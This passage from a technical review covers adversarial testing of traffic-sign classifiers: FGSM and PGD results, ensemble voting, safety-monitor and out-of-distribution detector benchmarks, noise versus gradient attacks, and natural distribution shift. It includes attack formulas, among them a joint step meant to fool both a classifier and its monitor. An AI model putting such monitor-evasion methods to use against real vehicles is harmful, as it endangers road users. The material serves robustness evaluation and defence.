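| VGG16 | None | 97.34% | 20 | 72 | 95.87% |
| VGG16 | FGSM | 96.50% | 29 | 94 | 94.27% |
| VGG16 | PGD | 56.77% | 195 | 1,522 | 64.52% |
| EfficientNetB0 | None | 98.16% | 16 | 25 | 97.15% |
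| EfficientNetB0 | FGSM | 97.32% | 22 | 45 | 95.97% |
| EfficientNetB0 | PGD | 55.47% | 118 | 1,497 | 70.23% |

PGD caused ten times as many severe errors in AlexNet as FGSM did with the same budget. Gao and colleagues report that the networks withstand FGSM and are highly vulnerable to PGD, but they do not explain why.

FGSM often misses errors that PGD finds, but a gap this wide is surprising for networks without adversarial training. In the 2016 ImageNet experiments, an ordinary network misclassified most images under FGSM alone. Gao and colleagues do not give the pixel scale of ε. On a 0-to-1 scale, 0.03 is nearly 8 grey levels, which would normally cause a much larger drop than 1.3 points. A fault in the FGSM code or a difference in scale between the two attacks could produce this pattern. Until someone rules these out, the FGSM rows are weak evidence that the networks are robust.

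In the PGD rows, VGG16 classified about 82 more images correctly than EfficientNetB0, but it made 77 more severe errors and also more minor ones. EfficientNetB0 therefore scores as safer for any positive scores the tester gives the two levels. A team choosing by robust accuracy alone would have picked VGG16.

These counts are still not a worst case, because neither attack is designed to cause dangerous mistakes. A tester who wants to know how often a severe error is possible can use targeted attacks instead. For a 60 km/h sign, the tester would run one attack toward each answer with a severity score of 10, such as "speed limit 120" or "stop". The sign counts as a severe failure if any of these attacks succeeds.

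### Three classifiers that vote

In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of the same program, in the hope that a bug in one will not appear in the others. Gao and colleagues applied the idea to sign recognition by combining their three networks. They tried several voting rules:

- **Majority voting** picks the label that at least two networks chose. If all three disagree, the system uses AlexNet's answer.
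- **Weighted voting** also counts labels, but some networks' votes count for more.
- **Simple soft voting** adds up the three networks' probabilities for each label and picks the highest total.
- **Weighted soft voting** multiplies each network's probabilities by its weight before adding them.

They made each network's weight inversely proportional to its risk score on the other half of the test images. This gave AlexNet 0.126, VGG16 0.301 and EfficientNetB0 0.573. The results at ε = 0.03 were:

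| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, FGSM | Severe errors, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD | Severe errors, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.28% | 92.95% | 52 | 46.90% | 539 |
| Majority | 97.89% | 97.66% | 15 | 61.74% | 338 |
| Weighted | 98.16% | 97.82% | 22 | 60.74% | 62 |
| Simple soft | 98.34% | 98.07% | 13 | 61.85% | 66 |
| Weighted soft | 98.35% | 98.15% | 15 | 62.20% | 48 |

Under PGD, majority voting was within half a percentage point of weighted soft voting in accuracy but made seven times as many severe errors. The tie-break rule is a likely cause. When an attack makes all three networks disagree, the rule uses the prediction of AlexNet, which makes the most severe errors of the three.

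When two systems have similar safety scores, their order can depend on the choice of 10 points for a severe error. Gao and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to suggest weights. On clean images, weighted voting with those weights made 14 severe and 46 minor errors, or 186 harm points. With the risk-based weights, it made 16 severe and 25 minor errors, or 185 points. If a severe error scored 11 instead of 10, the totals would be 200 and 201, and the order would reverse. Before ranking two systems, a tester should recalculate the totals with several plausible scores for a severe error.

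### Whether the attack was aimed at the vote

Gao and colleagues conclude that voting makes the system markedly more robust than a single model. That conclusion depends on which model's gradients they used to make the attack images, which they do not report.

In Gao and colleagues' tables, EfficientNetB0's weight of 0.573 is larger than the other two weights combined, so its answer always wins a weighted vote. On clean images, the weighted vote and EfficientNetB0 both score 98.16%, with 16 severe errors and 25 minor ones. They should also match under attack if the images are the same, but under PGD the weighted vote scored 60.74% and EfficientNetB0 scored 55.47%. Gao and colleagues drew new halves of the test set for the attacks, so the weights may have shifted slightly, but the exact match on clean images suggests that EfficientNetB0 still held more than half of the total weight. If so,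 it must have faced easier images in the voting test than in its own.

AlexNet has the same scores in both sets of results, which would make sense if the images in the voting test came from AlexNet's gradients. They would then be a white-box attack on AlexNet but only a transfer attack on the other two networks. This would also help explain why raising ε from 0.03 to 0.05 lowered each network's accuracy under PGD by four to six points in the single-network tests, but lowered the accuracy of weighted soft voting by only 0.03 points.

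The gap between 62.20% for the vote and 46.90% for AlexNet is therefore a poor measure of the benefit of voting. It is fairer to compare weighted soft voting with weighted voting, which is effectively EfficientNetB0 alone on the same images. By this measure, voting gained about 1.5 points of accuracy and cut severe errors from 62 to 48. This improvement is useful, but the accuracy gain is much smaller than the 15.3-point gap with AlexNet.

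A fair test would attack the vote itself. Let pA, pV and pE be the probabilities that AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 give the correct label. The loss of the weighted soft vote is

J = −log(0.126 pA + 0.301 pV + 0.573 pE)

The gradient of this loss is a weighted average of the three networks' gradients. Each network's weight is its share of the sum in brackets, so the attack pushes hardest against the network that contributes most to the correct answer. If all three probabilities are 0.9, EfficientNetB0 gets 57% of the weight. Once the attack has lowered pE to 0.1, EfficientNetB0's weight drops to 13% and VGG16's rises to 61%. FGSM calculates these weights only once, while PGD recalculates them at every step, so after PGD fools one network, most of the weight can shift to another.

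Majority voting has no useful gradient, because the result jumps when a network changes its answer. A tester can instead calculate the attack on the soft vote, then score the images with the majority rule. Each step takes three gradient calculations, one per network, which is little work given the risk of overrating the system. In the 2014 digit tests, an ensemble made more errors when the attack targeted all its members instead of one. A thorough tester should also attack each network separately, and count a sign as robust only if the vote is correct under every attack.

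### The LAAS-CNRS monitor benchmark

FMEA usually includes a third factor, the chance of detecting a failure before it does harm. Gao and colleagues left it out because their system has to work in real time. A safety monitor is meant to provide that detection automatically.

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, ran an early broad comparison at LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. They tested three monitors on a small network with about 100,000 weights:

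- **ALOOC** tries to reconstruct the image from what it learned about each class. It raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor.
- **Outside-the-Box** records the range of values inside the network during training. It raises an alarm when a new image produces values outside that range.
- **ODIN** adjusts the network's confidence values and raises an alarm when the adjusted confidence is low.

They built 79 test sets, mostly from GTSRB and CIFAR-10, by mixing unaltered images with one of five kinds of problem: new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, distribution shift, or FGSM. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses the counts of true and false alarms (TP and FP) and of correct and incorrect silences (TN and FN):

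MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect monitor scores 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a monitor that is always wrong scores −1. The coefficient is harder to inflate than accuracy. If 80% of the images are altered, a monitor that always raises an alarm is 80% accurate, even though its alarms don't help distinguish altered images from unaltered ones.

The scores on GTSRB for FGSM and for the heaviest setting of simulated weather were:

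| Monitor | FGSM | Heavy snow | Heavy fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOOC | 0.19 | 0.81 | −0.28 |
| Outside-the-Box | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| ODIN | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

ALOOC detected snow well but did worse than guessing on fog, and its FGSM score would not have predicted either result. On CIFAR-10, it scored −0.23 on FGSM images and 0.47 on heavy fog. An FGSM test therefore cannot replace a weather test, even when the monitor and the classifier stay the same. Ferreira and colleagues do not give ε for their FGSM images, so readers cannot tell how hard that test was.

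The false-alarm and miss columns may be swapped in the published results. ALOOC's false-alarm rate is listed as 0% in the snow test and 93% in the fog test, and its miss rate as 29% in both. But false alarms come from unaltered images, so adding snow or fog to other images should not change the false-alarm rate. For all three monitors, the rate that stays the same is the one labelled as misses. If the columns are swapped, ALOOC caught all the snow images and missed 93% of the fog images. Swapping them back would not change the correlation scores.

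The monitors also worsened performance on unaltered GTSRB images. The classifier's correlation score was 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor, mainly because the monitors rejected correct answers. Running ALOOC took about 0.23 seconds per image on a laptop processor, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about three metres. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that such monitors were not reliable enough for safety-critical use.

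### Measuring what a monitor prevents

A detection score can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose FGSM alters a stop sign but the classifier still answers "stop". A monitor that raises an alarm has correctly detected an altered image, but it has also thrown away a correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore distinguished between detecting altered images and preventing wrong answers. Guerin and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that benchmark, developed the idea into three measures:

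- **Safety gain** is the amount of hazard that the monitor removes.
- **Residual hazard** is the amount that remains.
- **Availability cost** is how much the monitor reduces the system's ability to do its job.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor.

These measures work well with a severity matrix. AlexNet's errors under FGSM at ε = 0.03 came to 716 harm points over 6,315 images. Suppose a monitor rejects 30 of the 52 severe errors, 80 of the 196 minor ones and 300 correct answers. It removes 30 × 10 + 80 × 1 = 380 points and leaves 336. The safety gain is then 0.060 per image, and the residual hazard is 0.053. The availability cost is the 300 rejected correct answers, or 4.8% of all images.

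This calculation assumes that rejecting an answer is safe. That may be reasonable if the car then slows down or asks the driver to take over, but if it carries on as if there were no sign, rejecting a correct "stop" could cause a collision. Gao and colleagues list a missing output as a type of failure. In the example, the monitor rejects 410 answers. If each rejection adds one harm point, the total with the monitor is 336 + 410 = 746, which is worse than the original 716. Testers should therefore specify what happens after an alarm and give that outcome a severity score too.

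### Detecting a shift across many images

Some monitors look for a change across a stream of images instead of judging each image separately. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) set ten confidence thresholds using ordinary ImageNet photographs. For each threshold, they calculated a lower limit on the share of such photographs that should pass it. If too few images in a recent window pass, the system reports a shift.

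They included FGSM among their tests, with budgets from 0.00007 to 0.0005, but they do not state the pixel scale. The largest budget is about 0.13 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1, or about 0.03 if the budget is in normalised units. Both are well below half a grey level, so saving the images as 8-bit files would erase the attack.

The attack still had a clear effect on images kept in memory as unrounded numbers. At the largest budget, it reduced a ResNet50's accuracy from about 80% to 59%. These results validly test whether the method can detect a subtle change in a network's confidence, but they do not show that it would detect an attack on images from a camera that outputs 8-bit pixels.

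AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered case a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing scores 50%. At ε = 0.0001, the method's AUROC was 71% with ten images in the window, 88% with 50 and 99% with 200. The best-known earlier method needed about 500 images to do as well.

Waiting for 200 images is slow for a vehicle, since at GTSRB's rate of 30 images per sign they would cover six or seven signs. The experiment also altered every image in the window. Tampering with a single stop sign would affect far fewer, and the car would need a warning before it reached the junction. This kind of monitor is better suited to detecting a dirty lens or a faulty software update than a single misread sign.

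### Detector results from 2026

An out-of-distribution detector gives each image a score for how unlike the training data it seems. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, tested such detectors against FGSM, a 50-step PGD attack, AutoAttack and simulated weather. The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1, with ε = 8/255 for the attacks:

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Snow | Fog |
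|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Energy (combines the raw class scores) | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| ODIN | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Mahalanobis (distance from training features) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| kNN+ (distance from nearest training images) | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| TASTE | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

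A team that tested only with FGSM would rank these detectors in almost the reverse of their order against stronger attacks. Softmax confidence was moderately useful against FGSM but scored 0.13 against PGD, so the attacked image usually scored as more normal than the clean one. This is probably because PGD keeps raising the loss after the classifier's answer has changed, which makes the network very confident in a wrong label. A monitor that rejects low-confidence answers would miss most of those errors.

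TASTE, Kozyra and Reinert's own method, had the opposite pattern. It did no better than guessing on FGSM images and was the best of the six against PGD and AutoAttack. It combines two things: how the classifier's output changes as each pixel changes, and the direction in which an image would become more typical of the training data. In symbols, the score for an image x is

Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

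Here f is the probability of the predicted label, p describes how common an image is in the training data, and Δf measures the curvature of f. In theory, the score averages to zero over the training data. It moves away from zero when images shift in a direction that affects the classifier's answer, and changes little under other shifts. Kozyra and Reinert estimated ∇log p with a diffusion model, a network that generates images.

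Even TASTE's best results fall far short of what a vehicle would need. With the threshold set for a true-positive rate of 95%, its false-positive rate was 80% for PGD and 60% for AutoAttack. It also did worse against smaller perturbations, which are the hardest for a person to see. Its AUROC against PGD was 0.76 at 8 grey levels, 0.50 at 4 and 0.43 at 2. None of the six detectors scored above 0.60 against PGD at 2 grey levels.

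Results on ImageNet also varied with the type of test. The ViM detector was the best at recognising pictures from unrelated datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.94, but averaged only 0.38 on adversarial examples. A variant of TASTE averaged 0.77 on adversarial examples and 0.85 on unrelated pictures. It took about 124 milliseconds per image on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, compared with 6 for softmax confidence. None of these experiments used traffic signs, so a manufacturer would have to repeat them with its own classifier and images.

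### Attacks on the monitor itself

Kozyra and Reinert's adversarial attacks targeted only the classifier, but an attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) describes two kinds of attack on a detector, altering an ordinary image so that the detector rejects it and altering an unusual image so that the detector accepts it. In the paper's example, an attacker hides fog on the road, so the car does not slow down. A false alarm can also do harm if it makes a car ignore a genuine stop sign.

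HALO trains a classifier to resist both kinds of attack. It adds altered ordinary images and altered outliers to the training data, and adds a term to the training objective that helps preserve performance on clean images. Compared with the next best method, it raised average AUROC by 3.15 points on a 100-point scale without an attack, by 8.99 points against attacks that cause false alarms, and by 6.79 points against attacks that hide unusual images. The unusual images came from outside the classifier's training distribution, such as a handwritten digit shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. The gains therefore don't measure how well the method would catch a stop sign that FGSM has altered so that the classifier labels it a speed-limit sign.

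To test a classifier and its monitor together, the attack needs to raise the classifier's loss and lower the monitor's alarm score at the same time. If g(x) is the alarm score, a one-step version is

x' = x + ε · sign(∇x [J(θ, x, y) − λ g(x)])

λ (lambda) sets how much the attack concentrates on the monitor. The tester should try several values, because the monitor may still raise the alarm if λ is small, and the classifier may still give the correct label if λ is large. A PGD version is a stronger test, for the reasons given earlier. If the monitor has no usable gradient, the tester can replace g with a smooth substitute, as with majority voting, or use an attack that needs no gradients. An image counts as a failure if the classifier mislabels it and the monitor accepts it. The severity matrix determines how much that failure adds to the risk.

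## Why random noise misses the failures FGSM finds

Random noise causes far fewer errors than FGSM at the same perturbation budget (ε), because the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel. This difference is the main reason to compute gradients. Noise is easier to use, since it needs no access to a model's weights and a tester can add it to photographs for any classifier, including a closed-source one.

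### Coin tosses on the toy classifier

At 8 grey levels, FGSM shifted the toy stop-sign classifier's score by 0.96, because each of the 3,072 pixel-value changes moved the score by about 0.00031 in the same direction. If the tester instead tosses a coin to decide whether each pixel value goes up or down by 8 grey levels, the average shift is zero and its standard deviation is 0.00031 × √3,072, or about 0.017. FGSM's shift is about 55 times that standard deviation.

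The stop sign with a score of 0.6 would flip only if at least 2,493 of the 3,072 coin tosses came out the harmful way. The average number of harmful tosses is 1,536, with a standard deviation of about 28, so the chance is below 1 in 10²⁵⁰. A sign with a score of 0.01 would flip in about 28% of noisy copies, but one with a score of 0.05 would flip in only 0.2%. Noise at this budget therefore finds little except signs that the classifier nearly got wrong without it.

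With n inputs and weights of equal size m, changing each input by ε with a random sign typically moves the score by ε × m × √n, while FGSM moves it by ε × m × n. FGSM's effect is therefore √n times larger, which is about 26 times for a 15 × 15 colour image, 55 for 32 × 32 and 388 for 224 × 224. The ratio is somewhat smaller when the weights differ in size.

Deep networks are not linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar rule for decision boundaries that curve only gently near the image. A step in a random direction has to be roughly √n times as long as the shortest step across the boundary. They also showed that this factor falls to √(n/m) when an attacker can search for the worst change within a random set of m directions. An attacker with 1% of the directions therefore needs a step only about ten times as long as the shortest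 one.

The same cancellation makes noise a weak substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on handwritten digits with a random change of +ε or −ε to each pixel. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training.

### Noise on German traffic signs

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of change on GTSRB in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023). They chose signs that look distinct, used 30 × 30 pixel images, and trained a separate small network for each pair of classes.

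Sutton and colleagues used an attack that follows the gradient itself, whereas plain FGSM follows only the gradient's sign. The attack tries 256 step lengths, up to a Euclidean length of 5 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, and keeps the shortest one that changes the classifier's answer. For each sign image on which the attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to a set multiple of the attack's length. They counted the image as flipped if any of these perturbations changed the answer.

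The attack succeeded on 77% of the test images that the networks had classified correctly. Random perturbations up to twice as long as the attack flipped only 0.36% of those signs. The figure rose to 5.1% at up to five times the length and 36% at up to ten times. These are medians over five pairs, taken separately for each measure, so the 77% and the 0.36% come from different pairs. The pairs themselves vary widely:

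| Pair of signs | Attack success rate | Flipped by noise, up to 2× length | Flipped by noise, up to 10× length | Average largest pixel change in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 20 / end of no passing (over 3.5 tons) | 94.7% | 0% | 62.4% | 79 grey levels |
| End of no passing (over 3.5 tons) / keep right | 33.0% | 2.8% | 10.6% | 10 grey levels |
| Keep right / turn right ahead | 66.1% | 0.4% | 36.1% | 36 grey levels |
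| Turn right ahead / road work | 77.0% | 0.2% | 81.9% | 79 grey levels |
| Road work / general caution | 89.4% | 0.4% | 31.6% | 43 grey levels |

Noise of twice the length has almost no effect on any pair. But the last column shows that the largest pixel changes in many of these attacks were not small, so the success rates are a poor guide to how the networks would do against FGSM at 8 grey levels.

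The noise at ten times the length was severe, typically changing every pixel value by about 33 grey levels for the keep-right and turn-right pair. The counting rule also favours noise, because a usual noise test tries one copy of each image, not 2,000. At ten times the length, only 4 of the 2,000 noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 aeroplane image changed the classifier's answer.

Larger images widened the gap, as the √n rule predicts. On ImageNet photographs with 150,528 input values each, the attack succeeded on 94.2% of images for a ResNet50 and 97.1% for a VGG19. Random noise vectors up to ten times as long as the attack's perturbation changed the predicted class for 2.5% and 1.4% of images, respectively.

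### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutton and colleagues also proved that random sampling is an inefficient way to find a nearby error. Suppose an image lies at distance d from a flat decision boundary, and a tester draws noisy copies evenly from all points within a larger distance r. The chance that one copy crosses the boundary is at most

½ × (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

For a fixed ratio of r to d, this chance shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs n grows. The theorem assumes that the boundary is flat as far out as the noise reaches, and that the noise keeps the same length relative to d as n grows. Noise with a fixed size per pixel does not meet the second assumption, because its total length grows with √n.

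In the traffic-sign tests, noise caused far more errors in real networks than this picture implies. With 2,700 inputs and r = 10d, each noisy copy should have at most about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of being misclassified. With 2,000 copies of each sign, at most 0.13% of the signs should then flip, but the median was 36%. One likely reason is that the attack followed a single gradient, so the nearest error may be closer than the one it found. If it were half as far away, about 0.5% of noisy copies would cross the boundary, and a set of 2,000 would almost always include one. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

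### Errors in noise as evidence of nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, put the emphasis on the errors that noise does cause. They add Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is flat and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is

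d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, a 1% error rate therefore means the boundary is 0.23 from the image. A typical noise vector in 3,072 dimensions has length 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is.

If we rotate the axes of image space so that one points straight at the boundary, only the noise along that axis can carry the image across. The noise along that axis has a standard deviation of 0.1 however many inputs there are. The noise along the other 3,071 axes makes the vector longer without bringing the image any closer to the boundary. An attack can put the whole length of its perturbation along the axis that points at the boundary. If the classifier's weights were all of equal size, FGSM would cover the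 distance of 0.23 by changing each pixel value by about 1 grey level, whereas the noise has a standard deviation of 25.5 grey levels.

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ that gives a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. They concluded that adversarial examples are no closer than one would expect from the error rates in noise, so explaining them doesn't require a strangely shaped boundary.

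The prediction is less accurate for individual photographs. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, one ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246 from the original photograph, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found a different error, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at only 0.024.

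The paper also proves a result that holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. If a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about Gaussian distributions. The result does not apply to the clean photograph the copies came from.

### How both findings hold at once

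The two papers use noise of very different lengths. Sutton and colleagues scale it to a small multiple of the attack, while the noise in Ford and colleagues' example is 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary. The table applies one flat boundary, 0.23 away in 3,072 dimensions, to both cases:

| Length of noise, relative to the distance | Standard deviation per pixel value | Chance that a noisy copy crosses the boundary |
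|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 grey levels | Below 1 in 10 to the power of 160 |
| 10 times | 11 grey levels | About 1 in 67 million |
| 24 times | 25.5 grey levels | 1 in 100 |
| 55 times | 59 grey levels | About 1 in 6 |

Two testers could draw different conclusions about the same classifier if they used different amounts of noise. One who used noise of 11 grey levels would find no errors and might call the classifier stable, while one who used 25.5 grey levels would see a few errors and could infer that the decision boundary was close.

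Errors in noise are therefore good evidence that adversarial examples exist, but a classifier's success in noise is very weak evidence that it is robust. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 1,000 noisy copies of a sign image at σ = 0.1. The tester can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such copies is below 0.3%. By the flat-boundary formula, the boundary is then at least 0.27 from the image, a distance that FGSM can cover by changing each pixel value by 1.3 grey levels. A classifier with a perfect score in noise can thus still fail under FGSM at ε = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

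### Choosing a test

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured both kinds of robustness for 229 trained networks. Their term for the noise measure is probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation. The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with noise drawn evenly between −ε and ε, were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Noisy copies still correct, ε = 0.03 | Noisy copies still correct, ε = 0.12 | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
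|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.00% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 49.46% |

If pixels run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.03 is about 8 grey levels. At that size, the three networks score within two points of each other on noise, although one withstands nearly half of the PGD attacks and the others almost none. Training on PGD images also helped against noise, but training on noise hardly helped against PGD.

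The noise columns cover only images that the network classified correctly before noise was added. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that remain correct. At ε = 0.03, this is about 92.6% for ordinary training and 83.5% for adversarial training, so a team concerned only with light sensor noise would do better with the ordinary network. At ε = 0.12, the adversarially trained network does better, with 79.5% against 44.6%.

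The right test depends on the hazard. *PRBench* argues that many applications only need the risk of an error to stay below a threshold, and that probabilistic robustness measures this risk. The argument is sound for random disturbances, provided the test noise matches what the camera produces, but it does not apply when someone chooses the perturbation. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) train networks directly for probabilistic robustness by giving less weight to the most extreme adversarial examples.

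Noise is also a useful control in an FGSM test. The tester replaces the signs of the gradient with random signs, keeps the same ε, clipping and rounding, and runs the classifier again. FGSM should cause many more errors than the control. If it does not, the attack code may be faulty or the gradients may be masked. The classifier may also be robust, or ε may be so large that any change ruins the image. The control images should also be saved in a lossless format. Ford and colleagues found that one ImageNet network was 57% accurate on very noisy photographs held in memory, but 10% accurate on the same photographs saved as JPEGs.

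Larger noise can help expose a false defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had seemed to work only because they masked gradients, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A defence that sharply raises FGSM accuracy but leaves accuracy in noise unchanged is therefore suspect. This check can also wrongly flag a real defence. The handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD resists small perturbations, but it scored 78.2% in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

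## How FGSM images differ from natural distribution shift

A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and deployment images that arises without anyone editing the images. On the road, this can happen when paint fades, snow falls, the car crosses a border, or the manufacturer fits a new camera. FGSM, like random noise, instead alters photographs that a tester already has. Natural shifts usually lower accuracy, as FGSM does, but training that reduces errors on one kind of image can increase errors on the other.

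### Changing the distribution or changing each image

Let D be the distribution that the training images came from, so that a random draw from D gives an image x and its correct label y. The ordinary error rate of a classifier f is

error(D) = P( f(x) ≠ y ), with (x, y) drawn from D

A natural shift replaces D with another distribution, D′:

error(D′) = P( f(x) ≠ y ), with (x, y) drawn from D′

D′ can differ from D in how each sign looks, for example because of snow or a new camera. It can also differ in how often each sign appears, because some countries put up far more wild animal warnings than others. Two classifiers used on the same road receive images from the same D′.

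FGSM keeps D and moves every image drawn from it:

FGSM error(D, ε) = P( f(x + ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y))) ≠ y ), with (x, y) drawn from D

The classifier's own weights, θ, are part of this formula, so two classifiers face different test images, and retraining changes the images again.

Because FGSM can miss errors, its error rate is only a lower bound on worst-case error, the share of images with at least one error anywhere within the perturbation budget:

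FGSM error(D, ε) ≤ worst-case error(D, ε)

Both sides of the bound refer to the same distribution D. An FGSM test on summer photographs gives a lower bound on the worst case close to those photographs, but no bound for snowy ones. Snow can change thousands of pixel values by 100 grey levels or more, far more than a budget of 8 allows. To test for deliberate changes in winter, a tester has to apply FGSM to winter photographs.

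An error rate measured on representative field data can be used directly in a forecast. Suppose that snow partly covers 2% of the signs a car passes, and that the classifier misreads 10% of those and 0.5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or 0.69%. An FGSM error rate of 80% cannot be used in this calculation, because the test does not measure what share of the signs a car passes would be altered this way, and without an attacker that share is practically zero.

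### Three sources of test images compared

Synthetic corruptions are noise, blur or simulated weather that software adds to existing images. They fall between FGSM images and natural shift because they are edited copies, as FGSM images are, but do not depend on the classifier being tested.

| | Natural shift | Synthetic corruption | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | New photographs from other conditions | Software effects on existing photographs | A gradient step on existing photographs |
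| Dependence on the model | None, unless someone picks photographs by the model's errors | None | Complete |
| Frequency in use | Measurable by sampling | Similar conditions occur, though not these exact images | Practically never without an attacker |
| Validity of labels | A person labels each photograph, and some signs are unreadable | Carried over from the original; doubtful at high severity | Carried over from the original; doubtful at large ε |
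| Cost | High: driving, waiting for the weather, labelling | Low | Low, but requires weights and gradients |
| Reuse after retraining | Yes, if the photographs stayed out of training | Yes, on the same condition | No, the tester has to recompute them |
| What a failure rate estimates | How often errors occur in the sampled conditions | The error rate for one simulated effect at one severity | A lower bound on worst-case error within the budget |

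The amount of field data needed rises steeply as the target error rate falls. If a classifier makes no mistakes on n independent signs, the tester can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 different physical signs. Even a perfect score on the GTSRB test set, which has about 421 physical signs, would support only a rate below about 0.7%, and only for German roads in daylight.

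### Signs from another country

A change of country is the easiest natural shift to study, because many countries have published sign datasets. *TSCLIP* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) combined ten of them and kept 46 common types of sign. Designs vary by country. Stop signs in China, Iran, India, Turkey and Russia carry words in local languages, and China and the United States have their own designs for "no overtaking".

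They trained networks on data from two regions and tested them on the other eight. Conventional image classifiers barely reached 75% accuracy, even though no one had attacked the images. Versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on a large collection of images with text descriptions, passed 90% after further training on signs.

A larger dataset from some of the same researchers narrows the gap. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled over a million images in 454 categories. For each of ten target datasets, they trained every network again from its usual starting weights. They left out the target dataset and, where it came from one region, all other images from that region. Two of their 19 networks scored as follows:

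| Test images | ResNet50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 92.6% | 95.3% |
| Ten held-out datasets, average | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| Held out: Germany (GTSRB) | 94.9% | 94.3% |
| Held out: Poland | 84.6% | 97.2% |
| Held out: Slovenia | 85.0% | 94.4% |
| Crops smaller than 30 × 30 pixels | 87.7% | 93.1% |
| Rare signs (fewer than 40 test images each) | 83.8% | 92.9% |

The 3.6-point gap between ResNet50's first two scores is a rough measure of the shift, because the test sets also differ in difficulty. ResNet50 did better on German signs it had never trained on than on the ordinary test set. Similar signs from other countries may have stayed in its training data, and the ordinary test set includes artificially blurred, brightened and rotated copies. A better comparison would be to train a second ResNet50 with the Polish training images included, then test both networks on the same Polish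 photographs. The difference between their scores would be the accuracy lost by never training on Polish signs.

The average also obscures the failure that would matter to a manufacturer entering Poland. ResNet50 misread about 15% of the Polish signs and 5% of the German ones, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this from its score on German signs. CLIP and ResNet50 made nearly the same number of errors on the German signs, but CLIP made fewer than a fifth as many on the Polish ones.

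### Faded paint

Wear on the sign itself is harder to sample, because badly damaged signs are rare and road authorities replace them. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) defines natural damage as irregular fading, cracks, corrosion and dirt from causes such as sunlight, rain and dust. The paper then computes damage that looks natural but causes a classifier to misread the sign, which makes the distinction between natural and deliberate changes less clear.

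To check realism, the paper compares the generated signs with photographs of real damaged ones, using a distance between sets of images on which lower is better. Its method scored 25.5, against 37.0 for an attack that changes only colours. On a second set of real damaged signs, the scores were 71.6 and 89.3. (All four published scores lie just below their own 95% confidence intervals, perhaps because resampling inflates the measure, but the intervals for the two methods do not overlap.)

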